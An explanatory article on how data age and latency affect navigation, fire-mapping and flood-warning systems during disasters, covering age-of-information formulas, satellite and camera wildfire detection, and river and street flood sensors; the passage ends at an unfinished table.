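# Data Delay in Real-Time AI Systems During Wildfires, Floods and Hurricanes

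## Data age, lead time and the safety of a decision

Data delay is the time between a change in the world and when a computer system can act on a record of it. Every system that uses information about the physical world has some delay. On an ordinary day, a few minutes rarely matter because roads and rivers change little in that time. During a wildfire, flood or hurricane, a road can become deadly before a report about it reaches anyone. Navigation apps, driverless taxis, flood forecasts and fire maps all have to work under those conditions.

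Suppose a driver asks a phone app for the way home at 6:00 on a rainy evening. The app uses a list of closed roads that a county employee checked at 5:00, when every entry was correct. At 5:20, a creek flooded a road that is not on the list. The software has not malfunctioned, but it chooses the flooded road because it is the shortest route.

According to Inside Science's *When the 'Magic' of Navigation Systems Fail* (2017), the app Waze sent one user onto a road under two feet of water during the February 2017 storms near Santa Cruz, California. Highway 17, the commuter route over the mountains, had eight reported accidents at once at one point, and the closures still did not appear in the navigation systems.

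### Terms

*Ground truth* is the actual state of the world at a given moment, such as whether a road is under water now. A system has only observations of it, each made at some earlier time. *Data age* is the time between an observation and its use, which is one hour in the driver's case. *Latency* is the part of data age that an observation spends travelling from the sensor or witness to the user. The *sampling interval* is the time between two observations of the same place, also called the revisit interval for satellites.

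NASA's *Data Latency* defines "real-time" satellite data as having a latency under one hour, and "near real-time" data as having a latency of one to three hours. This latency is measured only until the data become publicly available, so the labels don't account for the time a user's system takes to collect them.

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. For flash floods, the US National Weather Service calculates it for each county by subtracting the time it issued the warning from the time the event began, and it counts the lead time as zero if there was no warning, according to the National Academies' *Appendix D*. Lead time can vary by place within the same storm. In the Texas flood of July 4, 2025, it was 106 minutes at Hunt and far less at Kerrville, downstream, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas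 flood*. Lead time can also overstate how long people have to act, because it is measured from when the forecaster issues the warning, and people may receive it later. A Wireless Emergency Alert, the US government message sent to all compatible phones in a chosen area, can reach neighboring phones at different times depending on location and carrier, and a phone in airplane mode may never get it, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) notes.

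Observations come through three kinds of feed. A *sensor feed* carries automatic measurements from satellites, cameras, radar, gauges or vehicles. An *official feed* carries the warnings, evacuation orders and road closures that public authorities issue. A *crowdsourced feed* carries reports and movement data from members of the public, chiefly drivers. Waze, for example, combines the average speed of its users' phones with drivers' messages about blockages, and volunteer map editors verify the closures. Each kind of feed has a weakness. Traffic speeds, for example, make an empty road look like a good route even when a fire has emptied it, which partly explains why apps steered drivers toward the Skirball Fire in Los Angeles in December 2017. Around Santa Cruz, many commuters found only the state transportation department's bulletins and Facebook reliable.

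### From the hazard to the action

Delay accumulates over several steps. A change in the hazard goes unrecorded until something observes it, such as when a gauge takes its next reading, a satellite passes over, or a driver brakes. The observation then has to be transmitted. Katia Obraczka, a computer engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Inside Science that where cell service is spotty or jammed, hours can go by before a navigation server registers a problem. Processing then turns the raw signal into something usable, such as a water level or the coordinates of a fire. A person or program checks the result, the publisher posts it, and the AI system fetches it, often on a timer, and computes a decision. Finally, a vehicle or person has to carry out the decision, which on a mountain road may take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

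Faster computing reduces the time needed to process data and compute a decision, and it can speed up automatic checks. It doesn't reduce delays caused by waiting for the next observation, a dead cell tower, an official who wants a second report before closing a highway, or a family getting into a car. Operators can change how often the system fetches data by adjusting a setting, without buying anything.

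Even the processing step depends less on computing power than it seems to, because part of the wait in routine processing is for other data. *LANCE Data Access and Tools*, the page for NASA's rapid satellite service, reports that raw files arrive in 10 to 30 minutes and that the target for finished products is three hours, so most of the permitted time falls after the data have reached the ground. Standard products use the satellite's definitive orbit, which may not be available until later. According to NASA, the rapid products use a predicted orbit, and some use less accurate supporting data, which makes them faster but sacrifices some accuracy. At its fastest, NASA delivers satellite fire detections within 60 seconds.

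### The arithmetic

Suppose a sensor observes a place at a fixed interval T and each observation takes a latency d to arrive. At the moment an observation arrives it is already d old. No newer one comes for another T, so it ages to d + T before its successor replaces it. Plotted against time, data age is a sawtooth that climbs steadily from d to d + T and drops back, and its average is

d + T/2.

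The geostationary satellite images in NASA's online viewer are taken every 10 minutes and appear about 40 minutes after capture, so the newest image is between 40 and 50 minutes old, or 45 on average. Halving the latency would cut that average by 20 minutes, while taking images twice as often would cut it by only 2.5. If a satellite passes over a place every 12 hours and delivers its data in one minute, the average age is six hours and one minute. Faster delivery could reduce that by at most one minute, so more frequent passes would help far more.

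The user needs to know how far the hazard could have moved since the data were collected. If v is the hazard's top speed and A is the data age, it has moved at most v × A. For rising water, the same calculation works with height in place of distance. In July 2025, the Guadalupe River at Hunt rose from 10 feet to 37.5 feet in about 130 minutes. At that average rate, a reading 15 minutes old would be about three feet too low.

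A condition for safety follows. Let D be the distance between the hazard and the place in question at the time of the observation, and R the time it takes to decide and to finish acting. The decision is safe only if

A + R < D / v,

that is, if data age plus the time to decide and act is shorter than the time the hazard needs to cover the distance.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft maps a fire every 30 minutes, and each map reaches the routing system 15 minutes later. The latest map shows the front 3 km from a canyon road. The fire moves at 3 km an hour, so it will reach the road 60 minutes after the aircraft mapped it. A driver needs 20 minutes to get through the canyon, and the software finds the route in two seconds, which is negligible. The route is therefore safe only if the driver enters the canyon before the map is 40 minutes old.

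The map's age ranges from 15 to 45 minutes. A driver who requests a route during the last five minutes before a new map arrives gets an unsafe one, from the same software and feed that give other drivers a safe one. If requests come evenly, this affects one driver in six. At 45 minutes, the front has moved 2,250 meters and is 750 meters, or 15 minutes, from the road, while the map still shows it 3 km away. A designer who checks the inequality against the average age of 30 minutes will miss this, because 30 plus 20 is well under 60. The age to use is the maximum, d + T.

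In this example, cutting the latency from 15 minutes to 5, or the mapping interval from 30 minutes to 20, brings the worst case down to 55 minutes and makes every request safe. Finding the route ten times faster makes no difference. If the wind doubles the fire's speed, the front needs only 30 minutes, and even the freshest map under the original schedule fails, since 15 plus 20 is 35. The system then needs a *conservative default*, the cautious action it takes when it lacks data fresh enough to justify another.

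The inequality is a minimum requirement. It assumes a sound upper limit for v, but hazards can exceed the limits estimated for them. Wind can also carry embers far ahead of a fire front and start a new fire beside the road, which makes the original value of D wrong.

### When the decision itself is slow

For a conventional route planner, the computing part of R is negligible. It may not be for an agent built on a large language model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts. Developers usually train and test such agents in settings that don't change while the agent reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them in three simple games, including one about crossing a road through traffic, that advanced after a fixed amount of generated text whether or not the agent had finished. When the allowance was cut from 32,000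 tokens (pieces of text) per step to 4,000, the average score of an agent that reasoned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that had passed. In one game, the agent's snake kept moving while the agent reasoned and ran into a wall. A design that ran a quick responder alongside the slow planner fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call this the "stale state problem" and tried to reduce it by training a small language model. Among other changes, they gave the agent new observations while it was reasoning instead of after each action. In the game Snake, with 200 tokens between updates, this raised the reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. With only 50 tokens, the reward rose from 0.55 to just 0.60, because an agent with almost no time to reason gains little from being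 interrupted. Training that began slowly and gradually sped up raised it to 0.85. These are toy games with small penalties and don't measure anything about evacuations, but they show that an agent can start with fresh data and still act on old data because of the time it spends reasoning.

*Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018), a paper on queues of updates, finds that when decisions are made at random moments, the average age of the data behind them does not depend on how often they are made. For example, an app that recomputes a route every second from a closure list updated hourly may still be using information that is almost an hour old.

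### Age of information

In engineering research on data age, the central measure is the *age of information*, which is the age of the receiver's newest data at any given moment. If the source generated the newest update the receiver has at time u, the age of information at time t is t − u. The measure goes back to work on safety messages between cars, and Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser published its basic analysis in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012).

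Their surprising result concerns how often a source should send. The obvious answer is as often as the link allows. But if updates take varying times to transmit and wait their turn in a queue, a source that sends at full tilt fills the queue, and every update grows old in line. If it sends rarely, the queue stays empty and the receiver sits with an old value because nothing newer has come. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, give the average age for the standard model, in which updates arrive at random, transmission times vary at random, and the link serves updates in order of arrival:

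S × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

S is the average transmission time, and ρ is the load, the rate at which updates arrive as a share of what the link can carry. The term 1/ρ is large when updates are rare, and the last term grows without limit as the load approaches 1. Data age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, when the link is idle almost half the time. An operator could push the load toward 1 to get the most data through, or toward 0 to deliver each message quickly, but either choice would make the data older on average.

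The table gives the formula's values for a transmission time of one minute, next to the survey's result for a link that drops whatever it is sending as soon as newer data arrives.

| Load | Average age, in order of arrival | Average age, newest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| 0.53 | 3.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 0.90 | 10.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Sending the newest update first can reduce data age, but it has two limitations. When every transmission takes the same fixed time, frequent new updates keep interrupting earlier ones before any gets through, and age rises again. Discarding old updates also makes sense only among reports on the same thing. A newer reading of a creek can replace an older reading of that creek, but not a driver's report about a road.

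The measure also separates freshness from speed. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (Luo, Delfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes latency, the delay of individual messages, from timeliness, which is how fresh the receiver's knowledge of the source is. A gauge that reports once a day over a link with a delay of a hundredth of a second has very low latency, but its data is too old to be useful by evening.

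### Low age and low error

A recent observation can be less accurate than an old one. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) gives the example of hurricane wind speed, which may change slowly for a while and then quickly, so the age of a reading cannot fully determine how much the wind speed has changed since. For the randomly wandering signal studied in the paper, minimizing the average age of the samples also minimizes the average squared error if the sensor chooses its sampling times without looking at the signal. A sensor that monitors the signal can instead send a new sample once the value has moved by a set amount, which can make the error much smaller than under the schedule that minimizes age. A river gauge using this method would report when the water has risen six inches, for example, instead of when fifteen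 minutes have passed.

How fast error grows with data age depends on what the sensor measures. In the linear systems that Yates and colleagues describe, the error levels off if the system is stable and grows exponentially if it is unstable. According to research reviewed in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), loss does not always rise with age. In rush-hour traffic, for instance, yesterday's 8 a.m. speeds may predict today's 8 a.m. speeds better than today's 5 a.m. speeds do.

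Later measures therefore take into account whether the receiver's information is wrong. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of the same name, which stays at zero while the receiver's value is right, however old it is. Once the value becomes wrong, a penalty grows until the value is right again. One of the paper's examples is relaying news of fire outbreaks, where a failure does more harm the longer it lasts. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (Cosandal and Ulukus, 2026) adds the *age of staleness*, which is how long ago the receiver's current value was last true.

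The three measures can give different values for the same road. A road is open until 5:00, under water from 5:00 to 5:40, and washed out after that. The app lists it as open until 5:50, when a report from 5:30 arrives and changes the entry to "under water." At 6:00, the age of information is 30 minutes because the report is from 5:30. The age of incorrect information is 60 minutes because the entry has been wrong since 5:00. The age of staleness is 20 minutes because "under water" was true until 5:40. The new entry is wrong, but it is much better than the old one for a driver deciding whether to turn around, and only the age of staleness reflects that. If the road could only be open or closed, the age of incorrect information and the age of staleness would be the same.

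None of this distinguishes a flooded road that the app lists as open (a missed alarm) from an open road that it lists as flooded (a false alarm). Luo and colleagues describe measures that time the two errors separately, so a designer can give missed alarms more weight.

A routing system cannot use the error-based measures when it makes a decision, because it lacks the ground truth needed to compute how long its data have been wrong. It has to rely on the age of the data, which it can compute from a timestamp, and a cautious estimate of the hazard's speed. The error-based measures are still useful at the sensor, which measures the true value and can use them to decide when to send an update, and to investigators afterwards.

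### Faults that look like delay

An outdated map can send a car into floodwater, and so can a map whose data sources never detected the flood. When the problem is delay, the data's age climbs to d + T, then falls back to d when a new observation arrives, where d is the time an observation takes to reach the map and T is the interval between observations. Shortening any step between observation and map reduces the data's age.

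Faster data delivery does not help in places that no sensor covers. A closure list omits both roads that nobody has observed and roads that somebody has inspected and found dry, so a system that does not record which roads it has observations for will treat both as open, even though the unobserved roads may be flooded. The only fixes are to extend coverage or to mark unobserved places as "unknown."

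When a sensor that reports on a schedule stops sending, as when a river gauge's record breaks off during a flood, its data age passes d + T and keeps climbing, which reveals the failure. A stuck sensor is harder to detect because it keeps sending the same number with a fresh timestamp, so its data age looks normal. If a sensor sends only on change, silence can mean either an unchanged river level or a broken transmitter. A short periodic message confirming that the sensor still works distinguishes the two, but it adds back some of the traffic that sending only on change was meant to save.

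A system may also fail to use correct, recent data that it has already received. This may have happened, at least in part, during the Santa Cruz storms, when commuters were getting good information from the state's bulletins while the apps on their phones were wrong. The commuters' accounts do not show whether the apps never fetched the bulletins, fetched them late, or had them and still routed drivers by traffic speed. Only in the last case would the apps have ignored data, and a faster feed would not have changed that. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a log of what the system had received when it chose the route.

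## Satellites, cameras and aircraft that track wildfires

Satellites and infrared aircraft measure a wildfire's heat from a long way off, while cameras on mountaintops detect its smoke. These sources differ in how often they capture images, how sharp the images are and how long the data take to arrive, so a fire map that combines several of them mixes observations of very different ages.

### How each source detects a fire

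A polar-orbiting satellite orbits 700 to 800 km above Earth and covers a new strip of ground on each lap as the planet turns beneath it. NASA's fire maps rely on two instruments in such orbits. MODIS, the Moderate Resolution Imaging Spectroradiometer, has pixels 1 km wide and flew on the satellites Terra and Aqua. Its successor VIIRS, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite, has pixels 375 meters wide.

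The fleet of satellites that track wildfires is shrinking. Terra stopped observing Earth on December 1, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Terra stopped observing Earth. Planet changed how it corrects its images* (2026). Suomi NPP, the oldest satellite carrying VIIRS, was due to stop delivering data on November 2, according to NASA's *Suomi NPP Observations to Cease on November 2, 2026* (2026). NASA's *Transition from MODIS to VIIRS* (2025) put the start of Aqua's shutdown in late 2026 or early 2027. VIIRS continues on NOAA-20 and NOAA-21.

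A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 km above the equator and turns with the planet, so it always has the same view. The two American ones, GOES-East and GOES-West, image their whole side of Earth every 10 minutes, the contiguous United States every 5, and a smaller chosen area every minute. But from that height, each pixel is 2 km wide directly below the satellite and larger toward the poles. Near Los Angeles, which GOES-West views at an angle of about 45 degrees, one pixel covers roughly 2 by 3 km. OpenWFM's *Satellite Fire Data Products*, a technical guide, says that GOES fire locations include no correction for terrain. At that viewing angle, a fire on a ridge 1,500 meters high would appear about 1.5 km from its real position, possibly in the next canyon.

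GOES satellites can detect a fire far smaller than one pixel. In the infrared band they use for fire detection, flame at about 730°C gives off more than 5,000 times as much radiation as an equal area of ground at 27°C. A quarter acre of such flame covers about one four-thousandth of a 2 km pixel but more than doubles the pixel's brightness. The detection doesn't show where in the pixel the fire is.

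A typical mountaintop camera turns through a full circle every couple of minutes while software checks the frames for smoke. One camera gives only the smoke's direction, but two cameras that detect the same column can fix its position where their lines of sight cross. Because the cameras view the landscape from the side, a fire behind a ridge stays hidden until its smoke rises above the skyline. Timestamps don't record this delay.

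Infrared aircraft produce the sharpest maps, with pixels a few meters wide, because they fly only a few kilometers above the fire. Crews often map a large fire once a night, and analysts draw the perimeter in time for the morning briefing. By late afternoon, that map can be more than 12 hours old. An aircraft that circles the fire and transmits its maps can keep them only minutes old while it stays overhead.

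Newer satellites carry instruments designed for fires. The company Muon Space builds FireSat for the nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance, and the first three operational satellites reached orbit on July 7, 2026. Earth Fire Alliance (2026) puts the smallest detectable fire at 5 by 5 meters, about two parking spaces. According to HeliOps, an early group of fire agencies and scientists was to receive data at least twice a day from the last quarter of 2026. In late 2026, FireSat can detect smaller fires than its predecessors but doesn't yet provide more frequent observations. The operator is aiming for hourly passes by 2029 and passes every 20 minutes in the early 2030s. The California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *California Launches “FireSat” Wildfire-detection Satellites* (2026) gives a somewhat earlier date, 2030, for the full constellation of more than 50 satellites.

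The German company OroraTech also runs heat-sensing satellites. In October 2026, it announced a partnership with ICEYE (2026), an operator of radar satellites, for "near real-time" fire detection, tracking and damage assessment. NASA defines that phrase as a latency of up to three hours. Researchers at West Virginia University are trying to observe fires more often, using satellites that reposition themselves after detecting one, according to FireRescue1's *AI-guided satellites could give firefighters a new view of spreading wildfires* (2026).

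The table compares the sources as of early December 2026. The figures for cameras and aircraft are typical values because practice varies between agencies.

| Source | Latency | Sampling interval | Pixel size | Main blind spots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | About 25 seconds through US antennas; 60 to 125 minutes through NASA's global service | Up to about 12 hours per satellite | 1 km | Cloud; fires between passes | Terra ended December 1; Aqua near its end |
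| VIIRS | About 50 seconds through US antennas; 60 to 125 minutes globally | Up to about 11 hours with two satellites | 375 m | Cloud; fires between passes | Continues on NOAA-20 and NOAA-21 |
| GOES | From about 1 minute in NOAA's alerts; up to about 30 minutes on NASA's map | 1, 5 or 10 minutes | 2 km or more | Cloud; small fires; position errors in mountains | In service |
| AI-read cameras | Seconds to minutes, plus a human check | About 2 minutes | Grows with distance | Ridges, fog, thick smoke | In service |
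| Infrared aircraft | Minutes to hours | Often once a night; minutes while circling | A few meters | High wind, cloud, too few aircraft | In service |
| FireSat | Early service, no routine figure yet | About 12 hours; 20 minutes planned | About 80 m | Cloud; fires between passes | Three operational satellites |
| OroraTech | "Near real-time" | Depends on the size of the fleet | About 200 m | Cloud; fires between passes | In service |

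### Fast delivery and infrequent passes

The lowest satellite latency figures come from FIRMS, NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System, a public map of fire detections. Its US service starts processing data while the satellite is still overhead. Ground antennas receive the satellite's live broadcast, and a center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison merges the streams and runs the detection software on small slices of each pass. NASA's *FIRMS Adds Ultra Real-Time Data from MODIS and VIIRS* reports a latency of about 25 seconds for the MODIS sensor and 50 seconds for VIIRS. With the older method, users waited 15 to 20 minutes after the satellite had passed.

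In a June 2022 example from NASA's *Wildfire Detection in the US and Canada Within a Minute*, a satellite observed a fire at 12:17 and the map showed it at 12:19. Other antennas, in Honolulu and Monterey, forwarded their data only after the pass had finished, which took 20 to 30 minutes. Detections outside the antennas' range arrive within about three hours, according to NASA's *Fire Information for Resource Management System* (FIRMS). Two maps can therefore show the same detection at very different ages. *Worldwide Fire Products*, from SSEC in Wisconsin, lists the VIIRS product at about 30 minutes by direct broadcast and about three hours through FIRMS.

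These latencies are all measured from when the satellite observes the fire, and the wait before that can be much longer. The VIIRS satellites pass at around 1:30 p.m. and 1:30 a.m., with less than an hour between one satellite and the next. If a fire starts at 3 p.m., VIIRS cannot detect it until about 1 a.m. The detection reaches the map 50 seconds after the observation, when the fire has been burning for about ten hours.

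Terra's retirement lengthened this gap. By November 2026, its orbit had drifted to a crossing time of 8:32 a.m., according to NASA's *Terra*, so it also crossed at about 8:30 p.m. A satellite passing then could have detected the 3 p.m. fire after five and a half hours. The remaining satellites all pass at nearly the same times of day, so counting them doesn't reveal the longer gap.

The meaning of an empty area on the map therefore depends on when a satellite last passed and whether clouds blocked its view. At 2 p.m., shortly after a pass in clear weather, an empty area is fair evidence that no large fire is burning there. At 10 p.m., it is almost no evidence about fires that started in the evening. For this reason, FIRMS lets users display the satellites' tracks and pass times. A routing program also needs this information and a record of cloud cover before it can treat a missing detection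 as a sign of safety. NASA advises against using its near-real-time fire data for tactical decisions or to describe local conditions, and choosing an escape road involves both.

### A front moving at 3 km an hour

A fire front advancing at 3 km an hour, as in the canyon example, may have covered 9 km if the newest detection is three hours old. With a ten-minute-old detection, it has covered at most 0.5 km, less than the width of one GOES pixel.

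GOES wins this comparison on age, but the position is also uncertain by the width of the pixel. A rough measure of the total uncertainty adds that width to the distance the front may have moved:

pixel width + v × A.

For a GOES detection ten minutes old, this gives an uncertainty of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 km. For a VIIRS detection one minute old, it gives 0.375 + 0.05, or about 0.4 km. The VIIRS uncertainty grows by 50 meters a minute and passes 2.5 km when the detection is about 42 minutes old. VIIRS therefore gives the better position for about the first 40 minutes after a pass, and GOES does for most of the next ten hours.

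The large pixel also limits how much a short sampling interval can help. At 3 km an hour, the front takes 40 minutes to cross a 2 km pixel. GOES may take 40 images in that time, and the same pixel may be lit in every one. Changes in its brightness can show that the fire is getting stronger or weaker, but the front's position stays uncertain until the next pixel lights up.

The age of a detection also depends on how the data are delivered. GOES detections appear on NASA's map up to about 30 minutes after the observation, according to NASA's *Geostationary Active Fire Detection Data in FIRMS*, and the satellite observes again every 10 minutes. Just before an update, the newest detection may therefore be 40 minutes old, and the front may have moved 2 km, the width of one pixel. If an alert service takes one minute to process a scan made every five minutes, its newest detection is at most six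 minutes old, and the same front would have moved up to 300 meters.

### What AI adds

Software can watch every frame from every camera, which no team of people could do, but false alarms are a problem. A network of 1,000 cameras, each checked once every two minutes, would require 720,000 checks a day. If the software mistook fog, dust or cloud for smoke in one check out of a thousand, it would raise 720 false alarms a day. California has roughly 20 wildfires on an average day, so even if the software found all of them, about 97 percent of its alarms would be false.

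A designer can require smoke in two successive sweeps before the software raises an alarm, which adds two minutes. Errors in the two sweeps aren't independent, because a fog bank that the software mistakes for smoke is usually still there two minutes later. If they were independent, the second sweep would reduce the 720 false alarms to fewer than one a day. Because more false alarms than that remain, dispatch centers have people look at the images before sending a crew, which adds more delay. An accuracy figure for an AI camera is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms per day and the time that confirmation takes.

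The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built the Next Generation Fire System for its GOES satellites. On December 3, 2026, NOAA announced that the system had moved from testing to round-the-clock use. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Early success of AI-powered fire detection system is winning fans*, the system's algorithms search each new image for heat anomalies. They use patterns in space and time, so a pixel can stand out against its neighbors or against its own recent past. The system then maps the hot spot, sends an alert and keeps tracking the fire's spread and intensity.

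NOAA's Next Generation Fire System can send an alert as little as one minute after a fire's radiation reaches the satellite, according to a May 2025 NOAA press release reprinted in full in Unofficial Networks' *Next Generation Fire System (NGFS)*. Project manager Mike Pavolonis said in the release that he had seen alerts for fires as small as a quarter acre. Both are best-case figures. The size at which the system reliably detects a fire depends on how hot the fire burns, the background temperature and cloud cover.

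The alerts also reach the public through Watch Duty, a nonprofit fire-information service whose staff check reports before publishing them. Watch Duty's *Next Generation Fire System (NGFS) Heat Detections* explains that the shapes on the service's map are large because of the satellites' low resolution. A navigation program that treated such a shape as the burned area could close roads several kilometers from any flame. If it used the shape's center as the fire's location, it could leave a burning road open.

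AI models also turn scattered detections into one perimeter. Many do this by estimating when fire first reached each point on the map, known as its arrival time. The perimeter at 4 p.m. is the edge of the area with arrival times before 4 p.m. A detection at 3 p.m. means that fire had reached some part of the detected pixel by then. A clear view with no detection suggests that fire had not reached the pixel or was too weak to register, while a view blocked by cloud gives no information.

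GOES detections can help time a fire's movement between positions mapped by VIIRS. Suppose VIIRS detects fire in a valley at 1:30 p.m. and on a ridge 9 km away at 1:30 a.m. From these two observations alone, the front could have advanced slowly for 12 hours, or it could have reached the ridge in three hours and stopped. If GOES detected fire halfway to the ridge at 3 p.m., the front covered the first 4.5 km in an hour and a half, or 3 km an hour. At that speed, it could have reached the ridge by 4:30 p.m.

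Researchers can train a neural network to fill in the parts of a fire's perimeter that a satellite didn't observe. They train it on simulated fires, where the fire's arrival time is known at every point, so that it learns which shapes are plausible given the wind, slope and vegetation. The resulting nowcast looks more certain than it is, because a smooth line on a map doesn't show which parts were observed and which were filled in unless the designer marks them. Projecting the perimeter forward from the last observation is a separate step with its own errors.

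### Detection times against emergency calls

Automatic fire detection is naturally judged against the time of the first 911 call. In slides on the Next Generation Fire System, Pavolonis describes a fire in Inyo County, California, where a satellite detection was available 10 minutes before the first call. This is only one fire, in a large and thinly populated county. On the edge of a city, many people may notice smoke within minutes, so a satellite detection with the same delay could come after the first call.

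Liam Winstead of Watch Duty, which uses the system, said that it was often the first signal of a fire, and sometimes the only one, mainly in rural areas, according to SciJinks, a NOAA education site. Watch Duty also relied on the system for frequent updates during Nebraska's Morrill Fire, which began on March 12, 2026 and became the largest in the state's history. The system's lead over 911 calls doesn't measure how useful it is for tracking a fire that is already known.

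The largest body of evidence comes from the March 2025 fire outbreak in Oklahoma, but NOAA's accounts differ. In a May 2025 release, NOAA cited state officials in reporting that GOES was first to detect 19 fires, and estimated that the quick response saved more than $850 million in property. In a December 2026 release, it said the system detected 12 fires before other sources did and likely saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The counts may use different definitions, and the later one is safer to quote. The savings estimates depend on a model of how far the fires would have spread without the early response.

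Neither count is a detection rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many fires in the outbreak the system missed or found late. The May release doesn't include a false alarm rate either. NASA warns that the geostationary detection algorithms on its own map can make significant errors, including false detections and missed fires. It treats those data as provisional and displays only the detections with higher confidence, which removes many false alarms but may keep a small new fire off the map until it grows.

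The evidence for AI cameras has the same weakness. *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026) describes their use during one of the worst US fire years in at least a decade, so they are well past the demonstration stage. But a list of fires that the cameras found before anyone called doesn't show how well they work. A fair trial would fix the area and season in advance and count every fire and false alarm. For each fire, it would record when smoke first became visible, when the software raised an alarm, when a person confirmed it and when the first call came in. FireSat's plans put false detections below 5 percent for the full constellation, but that target can't be tested until enough satellites are flying.

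A lead over 911 calls, even if well measured, shows only how much sooner someone learns that a fire exists. Drivers using a navigation system also need to know where the fire is an hour later, when the calls have all come in and the front is moving.

### Smoke, embers and wind

The fires that most need tracking are often the hardest to observe, because an intense fire can build its own thundercloud directly overhead, and thick cloud blocks infrared light. Infrared passes fairly well through thin smoke, so heat sensors can find flames that a camera can't. In a May 2025 release, NOAA said the Next Generation Fire System can find hot spots "even through clouds and smoke". The Wisconsin center more cautiously calls the system more resilient to such obstructions because it corrects for the radiation they absorb. The standard GOES fire product has a separate code for fire pixels contaminated by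 cloud, and a routing program should include that code with the location.

Cameras are best at detecting a fire's first thin column of smoke. Once the fire is large, its smoke can hide the fire front, and wind can flatten the plume along the ground so that it covers the roads as well. A camera may then deliver a new image every two minutes that doesn't show where the fire is.

Embers cause a more basic problem because they can start new fires, called spot fires, a kilometer or more ahead of the front. A sensor has to detect each one as a separate ignition, while it is small and close to a much brighter fire. On GOES, a spot fire 1 km ahead may fall in the same pixel as the front, leaving the map unchanged. VIIRS could separate the two if it were passing overhead at the time. The main plume may hide the new smoke from a camera.

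In the canyon example, the front was 3 km from the road, or 60 minutes away, and a driver who needed 20 minutes could safely rely on a map up to 40 minutes old. If embers had already started a fire 1 km ahead of the front when the aircraft made the map, and the map didn't show it, the nearest fire would have been 2 km from the road, or 40 minutes away at the same speed. The map would then have been safe to use for only 20 minutes, and since it took 15 minutes to arrive, the driver would have had five minutes to use it. Faster delivery would have given the driver more time, but the map would still have omitted the spot fire. A program that can't detect spot fires has to allow for them, for instance by subtracting the distance embers could travel in the current wind from the distance shown on the map.

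An aircraft with an infrared scanner has the best chance of finding a spot fire early, because its pixels are small and it can stay over the area. But strong wind can ground it, as happened on the first night of the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025. Strong wind also speeds up the fire, so the fire's speed v and the data age A rise together. On the original schedule in the canyon example, the front moves at most 2.25 km between observation and use. If the wind doubles the fire's speed to 6 km an hour and grounds the aircraft until the last map is three hours old, that maximum rises to 18 km, eight times as far.

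## River gauges, radar and street sensors in flash floods

A flash flood can turn deadly about two hours after the first heavy rain, often in a valley with few instruments. Forecasters measure the rain with radar and rain gauges, and the runoff with river gauges. Some cities also have sensors that measure water on the streets.

### From the gauge to the forecaster

A river gauge measures the height of the water above a fixed point. More than 16,700 automated river and rain gauges in the United States send their readings through the GOES satellites, according to the National Weather Service training document *How GOES Data Gets to Your Office*. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs most of these gauges.

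A typical gauge takes a reading every 15 minutes and stores it. Once an hour, it sends its last four readings to a satellite, which relays them to a ground station. A computer decodes them, and another satellite link carries them to the forecast offices. Gauges take turns transmitting because there are too many to transmit at once.

In the document's example, a gauge on the Missouri River at Kansas City took a reading at 15:30 and transmitted it at about 15:39. The reading reached the forecast office's database at 15:42. Nine of the 12 minutes of latency came from waiting for the gauge's turn to transmit.

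The next report was due an hour later, at about 16:42. Until then, the newest reading available was from 15:30, which was 72 minutes old by the end of the wait. In the formula d + T for maximum data age, T is therefore the 60 minutes between transmissions, not the 15 minutes between readings. Taking readings every five minutes would give forecasters a more detailed record of the past hour, but would reduce the maximum age only to 67 minutes.

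Gauges can also send a short extra message when the river reaches a set height or rain reaches a set rate, which can reveal the start of a flood between hourly reports. USGS notes that gauges may also record and transmit more often during floods. In Kerr County, Texas, forecasters received river data every 15 minutes with a latency of 6 to 7 minutes, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The newest reading from a working gauge was therefore at most 22 minutes old.

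### What each sensor can miss

A weather radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes from raindrops, and software converts the echo strength into a rainfall rate. Radar covers valleys that have no instruments, but the conversion can be very inaccurate in an extreme storm. *Guadalupe River Hydrologic Assessment for the July 4, 2025 Flood Event* (Pantell, 2025), an engineering report for Kerr County, compares rain gauge and radar measurements over the same six hours. At one site, the gauge recorded 11.99 inches and the radar estimate was 8.75 inches, or 27 percent lower. At another, the gauge recorded 10.40 inches and the radar estimate was 6.50 inches, or 38 percent lower.

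The true gap was probably larger. The local river authority told Pantell that its rain gauges become less accurate when more than two inches fall in an hour. A gauge also measures rain at only one spot, and none of the authority's gauges stood where the rain was heaviest.

A river gauge measures a flood directly, but only once the water reaches it, so it can give towns downstream hours of notice while giving people upstream none.

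Street sensors detect whether a particular road is under water, which is what a driver needs to know. A common design, used by New York City's FloodNet network, is a pole-mounted ultrasonic sensor that measures the distance to the pavement below. When water covers the street, that distance shrinks by the water's depth. A parked car or a heap of snow can also shrink it, so software has to filter the readings. Each sensor covers a single low spot, and on a street without a sensor, the first evidence of flooding may be a driver's report or a stranded vehicle.

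| Sensor | What it measures | Maximum data age while working | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
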